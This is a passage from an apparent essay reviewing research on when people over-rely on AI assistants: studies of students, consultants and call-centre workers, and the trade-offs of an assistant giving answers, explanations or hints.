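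Interviews with 14 of the students gave a further reason not to sort people into types. All 14 described several kinds of reliance, which varied with the task. Seven described handing over most of their work, but only in the past. One said she had used AI for almost all her assignments until she realised she wasn't learning anything. Students may grow out of this, or they may admit it more easily once they have stopped, so 17 dependent students out of 382 is probably too few. The scoring lowers the number further, because a student who averaged 5 on dependent reliance and 6 on instrumental reliance counted only as instrumental.

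The strategic group has the opposite problem, because it includes people who hardly use AI. Of the 361 students who answered an open question, 47 said they refused to use AI on principle, and Hossain reports that these students came out as mildly strategic. Hossain also says that every student averaged at least 5 on one of the four types, which conflicts with the same paper's statement that the refusers scored near the bottom on all four. Hossain and Nawmi say they applied no minimum score.

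### What predicted the types

Hossain found that students' beliefs about AI, such as whether it would help them succeed and whether they enjoyed it, best predicted how strongly they agreed with the 20 statements overall. AI literacy best predicted which type a student was. Students who scored one point higher on the seven-point literacy measure had about a tenth the odds of being dependent rather than strategic (odds ratio 0.11).

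This probably exaggerates the effect of understanding AI. Judging by the reported averages, the literacy measure is the mean of two scores, one for understanding AI and one for experience with it, and the model also holds experience constant. Understanding must therefore rise by two points to raise the mean by one. A one-point rise in understanding is associated with √0.11 ≈ 0.33 times the odds, a threefold reduction instead of a tenfold one. A one-point rise in experience also raises the mean by half a point, so it is associated with 0.33 × 6.83 ≈ 2.3 times the odds, where 6.83 is the model's odds ratio for experience. All these figures are rough because there were only 17 dependent students. Some of the association also comes from overlap between the measures, since literacy includes students' ratings of their ability to detect errors and bias in AI text, and strategic reliance includes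 whether they looked for bias.

Neither paper shows which students write better. The students rated statements about using AI to improve the quality, clarity or originality of their work. Dependent students averaged 5.24 for quality and strategic students averaged 2.37. But a student who writes well without AI would also have to give a low rating. Hossain recognises this and argues that such questions measure how much AI contributed.

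### Learning from a finished letter

In the experiments reported in *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it. They have since added to the experiments and renamed the paper *Coach not crutch*.

In one experiment, 2,238 people recruited online spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter. They then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on another letter with an AI tool, practise without AI, or skip the practice. The tool instantly rewrote the letter according to the same principles. Afterwards everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, and 87% came back for a similar test the next day.

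In a later experiment with 2,003 people, one group could see the letter the AI had rewritten but not edit it. The table shows the advantage in unaided writing, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Same day | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: AI tool against practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| First experiment: AI tool against no practice | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Later experiment: AI tool against practising alone | 0.34 | 0.29 |
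| Later experiment: seeing the finished letter against practising alone | 0.37 | 0.32 |

People who saw only the finished letter learned as much as those who used the tool, in over two minutes less. They were in effect studying a worked example. The study gives stronger evidence about cause than most comparisons of answers and hints, because the researchers decided who would get a finished text. But nobody had to choose what to ask for, and no group received only hints.

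Practising alone was not a very demanding comparison. The practice lasted about four minutes, and the next day the people who had done it wrote no better than those who had skipped it (a difference of 0.05). A writing course would give students much more practice.

The scoring probably also favoured the AI groups. GPT-4o rated each letter on the same five principles the tool applied, so anyone who imitated the tool's short sentences and bullet points would score well. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two people (a correlation of 0.70), but those two people were also rating the letters on these principles. When other people chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, the advantage was smaller. In the first experiment, they chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone.

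The gap between the two measures was clearer in an experiment that compared the AI tool with feedback from professional editors. On the unaided test, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the five principles, but applicants from the two groups were equally likely to win the hypothetical interview. The AI group may have learned to follow the principles more closely without writing more persuasive letters.

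### Essays that people could not quote

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Over four months, 54 people, mostly students from five universities around Boston, wrote three essays on SAT questions, with 20 minutes for each, according to The Decoder. One group used GPT-4o, one used a search engine and one had no help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity in all three groups.

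The group that used GPT-4o showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is related. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays, and in an early session 83% could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Kosmyna and colleagues call these effects, as they accumulate, "cognitive debt".

People who hadn't composed a sentence would probably be unable to quote it. That inability shows they didn't memorise the text, but someone could forget every sentence of an essay and still have learned how to organise one. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, and add that the AI's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to remember. They also point out that people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no help,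 which doesn't fit the idea that all outside help adds to cognitive debt. But with 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The most relevant part of the study is its fourth session, in which people who had used GPT-4o wrote alone and people who had written alone used GPT-4o. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the former AI users' brain activity did not fully recover. But everyone wrote on a question they had seen before, and no group kept its old tool for comparison, so the effect of changing tools is hard to separate from the effect of knowing the question. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which group quoted its essays more accurately.

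They estimate that the study needed about 159 people to be reliable, and criticise its analysis of the brain recordings. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. They then counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, which does not measure overall brain activity.

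People in the study who had first written alone showed more brain activity when they were given ChatGPT, a result that The Hechinger Report highlighted and most coverage missed. Perhaps they were comparing its suggestions with an argument they had already worked out, in which case it would matter whether people write before they ask for help. Or they may just have been getting used to a new tool.

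### Imitating a text and composing one

The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Lira and colleagues tested whether people could improve a new letter, and point out that Kosmyna and colleagues gave no comparable test of writing skill. The tasks also involved different parts of writing. The cover letters already had their content, so people only had to revise them, and these people had just been taught what to look for. They could see that the AI had cut a long sentence or turned a paragraph into a list, and do the same to the next letter.

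The essay writers also had to find ideas, plan and draft, and GPT-4o could do all of it. A finished essay is a less complete model of that work, because it shows which reasons the writer chose but not which ones she rejected or why. Lira and colleagues doubt that their results apply to mathematics and programming, because a final answer often doesn't show how to reach it, and the same is true of much of an argument. They also suspect that people learn less from AI under time pressure, and some of the essay writers complained about the time limit.

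An experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025), which Hossain describes, shows that students can write a better essay without learning much. The researchers randomly assigned 117 students to get help with an essay from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist, or to get no help. The ChatGPT group had the highest essay scores but gained no more knowledge than the other groups and was no better at applying it elsewhere. Students in the ChatGPT group also put less effort than those in the expert and checklist groups into working out what the task required and evaluating their own work.

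How often people write for themselves afterwards probably matters too. Everyone in the cover-letter experiments saw at most a few AI texts and then had to write alone. A student who has an assistant write every essay gets plenty of model essays but no occasion to apply them. A teacher can hand out a model essay on another topic, so that students can imitate it but can't submit it. An assistant asked to write the essay produces one on the assigned topic, which the student can submit.

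## Whether the distinction holds when the assistant is not a tutor

Teachers set essays to make students practise. Outside school, people mostly write emails, scripts and forms because somebody needs the result, so it is less obvious that they lose anything by having an assistant do the work. The argument that they do, and that asking for a finished answer is therefore over-reliance, has four premises:

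1. The person needs, or wants, to be able to do the task unaided.
2. Because she gets the finished answer, she doesn't practise the task.
3. Without the assistant, she would have practised it and learned from it.
4. What she loses by not practising matters more to her than the time she saves.

If all four are true, asking has left her worse off by her own standards. The argument is only about skills, not about habitual dependence or accepting wrong answers.

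An upcoming exam makes the first premise true for a student, and compulsory homework makes the third likely. At work or at home, any of the four premises can be false.

### The same request from two people

| Request | Probably sensible delegation | Possible over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a script that moves last month's log files to the archive." | A senior developer who has written dozens of such scripts | A junior developer who will soon have to repair these scripts alone at night |
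| "Fill in this tax form from my records." | Someone who has sold an inherited house and won't need the form again | A shop owner who has to file the same form every month |
| "Write an email asking my landlord to repair the boiler." | A fluent speaker in a hurry | Someone learning the language who wants to manage without help |

The people in each of these pairs also have the same aim, unlike the beginners who asked for the same corrected line. Both developers want someone else to produce the script and neither plans to study it, so both are seeking executive help. Nelson-Le Gall's question about need also fails to identify the developer with more to lose. The senior developer doesn't need the help, because she could easily write the script herself, yet she has less to lose.

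The junior developer is over-relying only if the other premises are also true. Without an assistant, she might have copied a colleague's old script and learned little from that too. She may also be writing five other scripts by hand that week, in which case one more would teach her almost nothing.

The tax form shows how much the fourth premise depends on repetition. Suppose the shop owner needs three hours to work out the form the first time and half an hour each month after that. An assistant can fill it in for her, but while she doesn't understand the form, she has to spend 45 minutes each month looking up the boxes and checking the figures. If she did understand it, she could have the assistant fill it in and check the result in 20 minutes. Over a year, her options are:

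| What she does | Hours in a year |
|---|---|
| Learns the form and fills it in herself | 3 + 11 × 0.5 = 8.5 |
| Has the assistant fill it in and looks up every box | 12 × 0.75 = 9 |
| Learns the form in January, then has the assistant fill it in | 3 + 11 × 0.33 ≈ 6.7 |

With these invented figures, the shop owner does best by learning the form once and then seeking executive help eleven times. The person who sold a house would spend three hours learning a form that would take 45 minutes to complete with the assistant and check. The second row is probably too high, because someone who looks up the same boxes every month will get quicker at it. If the shop owner didn't check the form, she might spend only 15 minutes a month, or three hours a year. Learning the form therefore saves her time only if she has to check it.

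Many people's taxes fall between these two cases. In its June report on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that tax-related requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Someone who fills in a form once a year may forget how to do it before the next deadline, so learning it saves her less than it saves the shop owner.

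The language learner has a reason to practise, but if her boiler fails in January, she may care more about sending a clear email that day, and she can practise by writing to a friend the next week. She might also learn phrases from the assistant's email and reuse them, much as people in the cover-letter experiments learned from a finished letter. If she would otherwise have asked a neighbour to write the email, she has lost no practice.

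### Consultants doing data science

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment on what people learn at work when an assistant helps them with a task they can't do. In spring 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 986 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to one of two groups. One group had ChatGPT running GPT-4 and some training in using it for technical problems. The other had training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. About half, 487, finished the experiment.

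Each consultant did two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One task was to clean and combine data in Python, one tested statistical reasoning, and one was to build a model that predicted football results. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. The researchers compared the consultants' scores with those of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

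| Task | Points below the data scientists, with ChatGPT | Points below the data scientists, without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 14 | 63 |
| Statistics | 12 | 32 |
| Prediction | 26 | 43 |

Afterwards, everyone answered five questions without ChatGPT, including one on the probability of three heads in three coin tosses and one on filtering rows in Python. The two groups did about equally well. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

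The evidence for this is weaker than the comparison suggests. Nobody had to repeat a coding task without ChatGPT, and five short questions after up to three hours of work are a rough measure of what someone has learned. Still, consultants who had just produced nearly professional code with ChatGPT seem to have known no more about programming than those who had struggled without it, so the code doesn't prove to an employer that a consultant can now program.

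But she also seems to have known no less than the consultants who worked without ChatGPT. They spent their time on the same tasks and scored no higher on the five questions, so the researchers detected no loss of learning from using ChatGPT. In the trial of developers learning a Python library, by contrast, those with an assistant did worse on the quiz. One possible reason is that the developers already knew Python, while the tasks were far too difficult for the consultants without ChatGPT, none of whom got a perfect score on the coding task. If so, the third premise can be false even for people who would have practised, because they would have learned little from practice that was much too hard.

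The consultants with ChatGPT did some of the work too. The researchers had designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong on its own, and people had to guide and correct it. Guiding and correcting it still didn't improve their answers to the five questions. Current assistants could probably do all three tasks alone, which would leave a consultant even less to practise. Whether that matters depends on the first premise. A consultant who needs one data set cleaned and doesn't want to become a data scientist loses nothing she wanted by having the assistant do it.

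### Checking the work

A worker may need to understand a task even if she never wants to do it herself, because she is responsible for the result. The BCG Henderson Institute warned in its discussion of the experiment that employees may not know enough to check their work, and so may miss the AI's mistakes.

The experiment somewhat supports this worry. Consultants who had used ChatGPT were more confident than the others that it could solve four problems it couldn't solve, such as finding the best move in a game of noughts and crosses. The difference was 5 to 10 percentage points on each problem. A few hours of successful use apparently made the consultants worse at judging when they needed to check. Newer models have different weaknesses, but people could misjudge those in the same way.

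However, people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. The shop owner can compare the total on her tax form with her bank statement, and a developer can try a script on copies of the files. An assistant can also help with checking. The statistics task in the BCG experiment included finding the faults in a flawed analysis of the kind an AI might produce, and consultants with ChatGPT scored 20 points higher on the task than those without it. Knowing something about the subject helped too. Among consultants with ChatGPT, those already comfortable with coding came within five points of the data scientists on both the coding and statistics tasks.

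A worker who is responsible for a result needs to know enough to check it, which may be much less than she would need to know to produce it. A tax form with a known total is easy to check. It is harder to check whether a prediction model will still work next year, and someone who can do that could perhaps have built the model.

Even people who know enough to check an assistant's work may not have the time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied staff who use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By August, these agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff had begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than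 most companies do. But under such conditions, a senior developer with the skill to check every line still has to choose which lines to read, so she needs to know where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Novices and habits

The first premise is more often true of novices, because many people learn a job by doing it. Nelson-Le Gall extended her account of instrumental help-seeking to adults. Newcomers ask experienced colleagues to help them learn the job, and apprentices have a mentor who plans, monitors and corrects their work, giving more help when they need it. The simple, routine tasks that mentors can safely give an apprentice are also easy to hand to an AI assistant. A junior developer who delegates all of them may never get the practice that her senior colleagues had.

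But she can lose that practice only if someone would have given her the tasks. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic had been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of agents grew. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neither result shows that junior staff learn less once hired. But if AI caused the reduced hiring, some would-be novices lose all their practice at work, and asking an assistant for hints won't replace it.

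Employers may also be changing what a novice needs to learn. Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to implement things. If that spreads, writing a script unaided may matter less to a junior developer's career. But people may acquire judgement largely by implementing things badly and having to fix them. A company that will need senior developers in ten years has reason to worry about this even if its junior staff are happy to delegate. That would be a harm to the company, and it would be over-reliance only if the staff themselves came to regret delegating.

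Another worry is that delegating becomes a habit. Someone who starts by handing over scripts she could easily write herself may go on to hand over work she would have learned from. The available evidence doesn't show this happening, but it is weak. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were more likely to work on something with Claude over several rounds and much less likely to simply tell it what to produce, which is the opposite of what we would expect if delegating became a habit. However, Anthropic compared different people at one point in time, and its comparison left out those who had tried Claude and stopped using it.

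For its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. 68% said they learned more with AI, and the share was about the same among those who delegated a lot and those who delegated little. Anthropic acknowledges that people could report learning more while their skills eroded. In Lehmann and colleagues' programming experiments, learners overestimated how much they had learned with an assistant. To find out whether delegation spreads, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more, record which tasks they handed over, and test them on the ones they said they wanted to be able to do.

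### Asking colleagues for help

Psychologists studied how adults ask for help at work long before AI assistants existed. Much of this research uses Arie Nadler's terms, which call instrumental help-seeking "autonomous" and executive help-seeking "dependent". *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* tests whether people have a stable tendency towards one or the other.

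The kind of help people seek also depends on their circumstances. *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (Ciciora, 2021) reports on research by Yihao Liu, Fan Xuan Chen and colleagues. Employees sought more autonomous help when they faced demands they saw as a chance to learn, and more dependent help when they faced red tape, office politics or unclear responsibilities. This makes sense if people don't want to become good at things they consider a waste of time, and filling in the tax form may be one of them.

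People who sought autonomous help tended to get better performance ratings from supervisors, while colleagues and supervisors thought less of the abilities of people who sought dependent help. These ratings partly reflect impressions. Chen points out that asking how to do something shows colleagues that a person is independent and wants to learn. Someone who asks for the solution may therefore lose some standing even if she loses no skill.

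*The Impact of Help-Seeking on Individual Task Performance* (Bamberger and Geller, 2011) used a more objective measure, the number of calls handled per hour by 110 new employees at an Israeli telephone company's call centres. One month after starting, the employees rated how far they agreed with 13 statements. Some described dependent help-seeking, such as preferring to have someone solve a problem before trying it oneself, and others described autonomous help-seeking, such as asking for the general principle behind a problem. Six months later, the employees reported how much help they had sought from each member of their team.

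How much employees asked for help had no significant association with their performance unless the analysis included the kind of help they preferred. Employees who asked more handled more calls an hour if they scored relatively low on the dependent statements or relatively high on the autonomous ones. Among those who scored high on the dependent statements, asking more was not significantly associated with the number of calls they handled. Among those who scored low on them, asking one standard deviation more corresponds to 0.43 × 1.26 ≈ 0.54 more calls an hour, or about 4% of the average of 13.3.

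This is stronger evidence that asking for help benefits people who want to learn than that it harms people who want solutions. In a smaller analysis of 56 employees, those who cared less about learning made fewer sales if they asked for more help, but scores on the dependent statements made no significant difference. Part of the main result could also come from performance affecting how much employees asked for help, since they reported their requests for the same month in which the researchers counted their calls. Bamberger and Geller looked for signs of this and found none, but 110 people is a small sample for such a test.

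After controlling for other factors, the researchers also found that employees who agreed more strongly with the autonomous statements, which were about wanting to learn, handled slightly fewer calls. Bamberger and Geller suggest that curious people may try to learn more than such standardised work requires. They add that dependent help-seeking may be better when work is urgent and unpredictable, as in the trauma unit of a military field hospital. A medic who needs a colleague to stop a patient's bleeding can ask afterwards how it is done. This may be one of the cases Nelson-Le Gall had in mind when she conceded that some problems call for executive help.

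### A helper who can be asked all day

Bamberger and Geller's explanation of why dependent help-seeking should hurt performance assumes that the helper is a person. An employee who never learns the solution has to ask again whenever the problem comes back, which takes time from her own work. Her colleagues get tired of her requests, so she turns to people who are more willing to help but know less. Little of this applies to an assistant. If an employee needs the same script every Monday, an assistant will write it in a few seconds each time, and the tenth reply will be no worse than the first. An employee who never learns to write the script may get through as much work as one who does, as long as she has the assistant. The call-centre results are therefore a poor guide to how asking an assistant for help affects performance.

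When an employee asks a colleague for help, the interruption gives both of them a reason to want the employee to learn. The colleague can prevent further interruptions by teaching the employee how to solve the problem. She can also refuse, or ask what the employee has tried, to get a rough idea of whether the employee needs help. A mentor has a duty to teach, and others may judge her by how the apprentice turns out. An AI assistant has no such duty unless its developer builds something like it into the system, and a user who asks again interrupts nobody.

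Human helpers don't always teach when they should, either. Flynn (2014) describes experiments in which people tended to give ready-made help to those they saw as weak and to teach those they saw as competent. A junior employee whose colleagues see her as weak may therefore get answers from them even when she would rather have an explanation. But she can ask an AI assistant to explain as many times as she likes.

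A user can also ask an assistant for help without embarrassment. Hou, Mettille and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, surveyed 47 computing students in 2023 and interviewed eight others. Some preferred ChatGPT because they could keep asking follow-up questions without bothering anyone, and one felt it was rude to do this to a person. Nelson-Le Gall's review reports that people with high self-esteem were less likely to ask for help if they didn't expect to be able to return the favour, which isn't a concern with an assistant.

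When asking is easier and less embarrassing, people will probably seek more help of both kinds, instrumental and executive. A junior developer who was too ashamed to ask a colleague why a script needs a certain line can now ask an assistant, and get the kind of help Nelson-Le Gall would have wanted her to seek. But embarrassment also used to stop people from asking a colleague to do a whole task for them, or to write twenty scripts in a day, and an assistant removes that restraint too. Which effect is larger probably differs from person to person. Both kinds of help-seeking could rise in the same workplace, so a rise in one is hard to interpret without knowing whether the other rose too.

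### What "doing" and "automation" leave out

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages to ChatGPT into three groups. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. An earlier study with the same categories, summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, found that 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among messages about work, 56% were doing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it.

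It is tempting to treat "doing" as executive help-seeking and "asking" as instrumental, but the categories don't match.

| Message | Likely category | Kind of help-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| "What is x if 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5?", from a student who will copy the answer | Asking | Executive |
| "Write ten equations like this for me to practise on." | Doing | Instrumental |
| "Write this script", from a developer who will study it | Doing | Instrumental |
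| "Translate this letter", from someone who isn't learning the language | Doing | Executive, and probably harmless |

OpenAI also classifies each message separately. If someone has ChatGPT write a script and then asks how it works, the two messages count as different types, even though the follow-up question makes the script something to learn from. The figures exclude business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so they omit much of the work that people delegate to OpenAI's systems.

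Anthropic sorts whole conversations into five types, which it groups into two categories. "Automation" covers telling Claude what to produce, such as a translation, and having it produce something and then asking for changes. "Augmentation" covers working on a task over several rounds, having Claude check something, and learning. Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land.

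The learning type of augmentation is close to instrumental help-seeking, but the other types needn't be. A manager may spend ten rounds improving a report with Claude and be no better at writing reports afterwards. The amount of back-and-forth also depends on the product. In Anthropic's June report, the typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds, while the typical session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single user prompt. A writer who switched from chat to Claude Code might move from augmentation to automation even if what she wanted to learn hadn't changed.

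Anthropic also sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework, which helps show what the output is for. Documents and reports were the most common output in coursework (21%), followed by explanations (20%). A report that Claude writes for a course is more likely to be a sign of over-reliance than one it writes for an office, because the course is probably meant to teach the student to write such reports. But a trainee may have requested the office report, and the student may have wanted an example to study. Neither company's categories show whether the user could have done the task herself, whether she will ever have to, or what she would have done without the assistant.

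### A narrower test

The pairs of people at the start made the same executive requests for the same reasons, so outside school a test for over-reliance has to include more than the request and its aim. Regular requests for a finished answer are a sign of lost or missing skill if three conditions hold. First, the person will have to do the task or judge the result without the assistant, or wants to be able to. Second, she would otherwise have practised the task enough to learn it, and isn't getting that practice elsewhere. Third, she wouldn't accept the loss in exchange for the time saved if she knew how large it was. The third condition specifies "if she knew" because people can be wrong about how much they are learning.

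The shop owner who learned her tax form in January and has delegated it ever since passes easily, because she can still check every return. The person who sold a house also passes, provided she has some way to check her one form. The language learner has little to worry about if she asked for one email during a cold week, but more if an assistant has written all her emails for a year and she still hopes to manage without it. The junior developer has a problem if she has delegated every script since she was hired and her first night shift is next month, but probably not if she has been writing other scripts by hand.

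This test is harder to apply than counting requests, since it depends on what would have happened without the assistant and on what the person will need later. The junior developer's employer may know more than she does about what she will need. But she can find out how well she can write scripts on her own by writing one a month with the assistant switched off, while a colleague is still around to help if it goes wrong.

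## What an assistant should do when asked for the finished answer

The junior developer could also practise with the assistant on, if it gave her hints instead of scripts. But the senior developer, who asks for the same script in the same words, would find the hints a nuisance. An assistant asked for a finished answer can give it, give it with an explanation, ask what the person wants, or withhold it and offer hints.

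### One bug, four replies

Suppose someone pastes in a function that should report whether any value occurs twice in a list, and writes "Fix this." The function uses nested loops to compare each item with the items after it, but the inner loop starts at i, the outer loop's current position, instead of at i + 1. The function therefore compares the first item with itself and reports a duplicate in every list that isn't empty. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave this bug to students in a university programming course.

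The request might come from one of those students, or from an employee who wants to know whether her company has paid any invoice twice.

| Policy | Reply | The student | The employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | The function, with i + 1 | Hands it in and may never find out what was wrong | Runs it on the invoices |
| Give it with an explanation | The same, plus a sentence about the item compared with itself | Learns the reason if she reads the sentence | Runs it on the invoices |
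| Ask | "Do you want the fix, or help finding the bug?" | Gets hints if she wants to learn and admits it | Gets the fix one message later |
| Withhold it and offer hints | "What does the function compare first?" | Probably finds the bug | Has to debug a program she never wanted to understand, or tries another assistant |

If the assistant gives the line to a student who wanted to learn, she misses some practice with loops. She can make up for part of this by asking why the line works, as the two top scorers in the Trio experiment did. An employee who gets only hints still has a broken function and unchecked invoices. But the employee knows at once that she hasn't got what she asked for and can insist on it, while the student may not notice that she has missed anything.

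Adding an explanation takes at most a few seconds of the employee's time and gives the student a worked example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those given worked solutions written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17% in mathematics, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. This is evidence that people can learn from complete solutions, but the experiment did not compare them with hints. The student may also skip the explanation, and if the fix is wrong, a fluent explanation may make her more likely to believe it.

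### When it is worth asking

Asking users whether they want to learn seems like the obvious compromise, since it takes only a little of each person's time. Suppose that a learner who misses the practice needs 10 minutes of extra study later, that withholding the answer delays a worker by 5 minutes, and that reading and answering a question takes 15 seconds. The average time lost per request then depends on how many users want to learn.

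| Share who want to learn | Give the answer | Withhold it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 minutes | 4.95 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| 20% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.25 minutes |

With these invented figures, asking is better than simply giving the answer if more than one person in 40 wants to learn. But this assumes that people know what they want and answer truthfully. If half the learners claimed to want only the fix, asking would be worthwhile only if more than one person in 20 wanted to learn. Ten minutes is also a lot to lose from one small bug. If the loss were one minute and everyone answered truthfully, more than one person in four would have to want to learn. Asking therefore makes sense on a platform that students and professionals share, but would waste time in a company's coding agent. An assistant could also ask once at the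 start of a project and remember the reply, although people's aims may change during it.

An assistant could try to infer what someone wants from what she has been doing, instead of asking her. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 480 students in introductory Python courses typed, paused and ran their code before they asked an AI tutor for help, and used this to try to predict whether the next request would be "guided" or "dependent", which roughly correspond to instrumental and executive. Given the activity before one request of each kind, the model could tell which was which about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far too inaccurate for deciding who should be refused an answer, but it might help an assistant decide whom to ask about what they want. Everyone in the data was a student, so the study did not test whether the model could recognise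 an employee.

Barron and colleagues also gave the tutor instructions that took account of students' behaviour. With these instructions, students did no independent work in 20.7% of the gaps between requests, compared with 50.0% without them. The researchers describe the comparison as preliminary, and more activity between requests doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

### Hints against answers in a high school

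The high-school trial mentioned earlier provides the best evidence on withholding answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students "GPT Base", a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others "GPT Tutor", which gave hints and had instructions meant to protect learning. Both chatbots used GPT-4. A control group practised with textbooks and class notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes from the ninth to the eleventh grade. The students covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, then took an exam without AI.

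| Group | Practice, compared with controls | Exam, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm disappeared |

These percentages are relative to the controls' grades. If the controls had averaged 60 on the exam, for example, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The practice problems must have been hard. The controls must have averaged less than about 44% on them, because otherwise a group that did 127% better would have scored above 100%.

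Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The trial was randomized, so these students' lower exam grades are unlikely to be due to weaker students choosing GPT Base. It is less clear how much of the difference between the chatbots came from withholding answers. That change alone should have made GPT Tutor raise practice grades less than GPT Base did. GPT Tutor raised them much more, so its instructions probably improved the help in other ways too, perhaps by making it more accurate.

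GPT Tutor protected students from most of the harm, but it didn't raise their exam grades. Students who used it more than doubled their practice grades, then did about as well in the exam as students who had practised from a textbook. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, people who asked for hints also did no better than the controls. A school with GPT Base would have good reason to switch to GPT Tutor, but a school with only textbooks couldn't expect either tool to raise exam grades. A school that judged GPT Tutor by practice grades would greatly overestimate its benefit.

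### A button that shows the solution

Kapoor and colleagues let students choose between hints and answers. In one weekly lab in late 2024, 885 students had access to a GPT-4o chatbot that would explain ideas but was instructed not to write code. After starting a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button to get a full solution with an explanation. The three tasks were to write a function that tests for prime numbers, fix one that looks for duplicates, and fix one that adds up the numbers around a cell in a grid.

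| Tasks on which they used the button | Students | Average mark in supervised exams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 73 |
| One | 160 | 72 |
| Two | 158 | 73 |
| All three | 122 | 66 |

Half the students used the button at least once, and 14% used it every time. Barron and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that students "bypass" restrictions when they can. That description is harsh, because the teachers had told students they were welcome to use the button. The instructions for the first task even had them begin by asking the chatbot to write the function, which the chatbot wasn't supposed to do. The chatbot also lacked the task descriptions, which the model behind the button had. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have frustrated students and made them more likely to press the button.

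Many students seem to have used the button selectively. Only 17% used it to fix the duplicates function, where one character sequence was wrong, compared with 39% for the prime numbers and 38% for the grid. Students who used it once or twice did as well in the exams as those who never used it. Those who used it three times scored about seven marks lower, but three short tasks could hardly have lowered their scores that much. Kapoor and colleagues think it likely that struggling students needed the solutions more.

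In written comments from 839 students, the most common reason for using the button was to get unstuck or check their work. Some worked backwards from the solution, as they would with a worked example. Others were short of time or wanted to see whether the AI could do the task, and a few admitted to laziness. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Many of those who didn't press it wanted to solve the problems themselves, and some felt that using it would be cheating even though it was allowed. The button evidently served both executive and instrumental help-seekers, so the 50% doesn't measure how many wanted someone else to do the work.

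Students would still want solutions if the button were removed. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a tutor that gave programming students hints based on their course materials. Students found it helpful, but some still tried to get it to produce complete solutions.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have also offered study modes, which guide people with questions and hints instead of answering at once. The "See Solution" results are only a rough guide to how people will use these modes. Kapoor and colleagues' students started with hints and had to press a button for the answer, whereas people usually choose to enter a study mode and can get the answer by going back to the ordinary chat. People who choose a study mode probably also care more about learning than the average student in a compulsory lab. Whether people start with hints or in the ordinary chat may matter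 a good deal, because in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, just being able to copy and paste led people to ask for more solutions.

### What developers say they want

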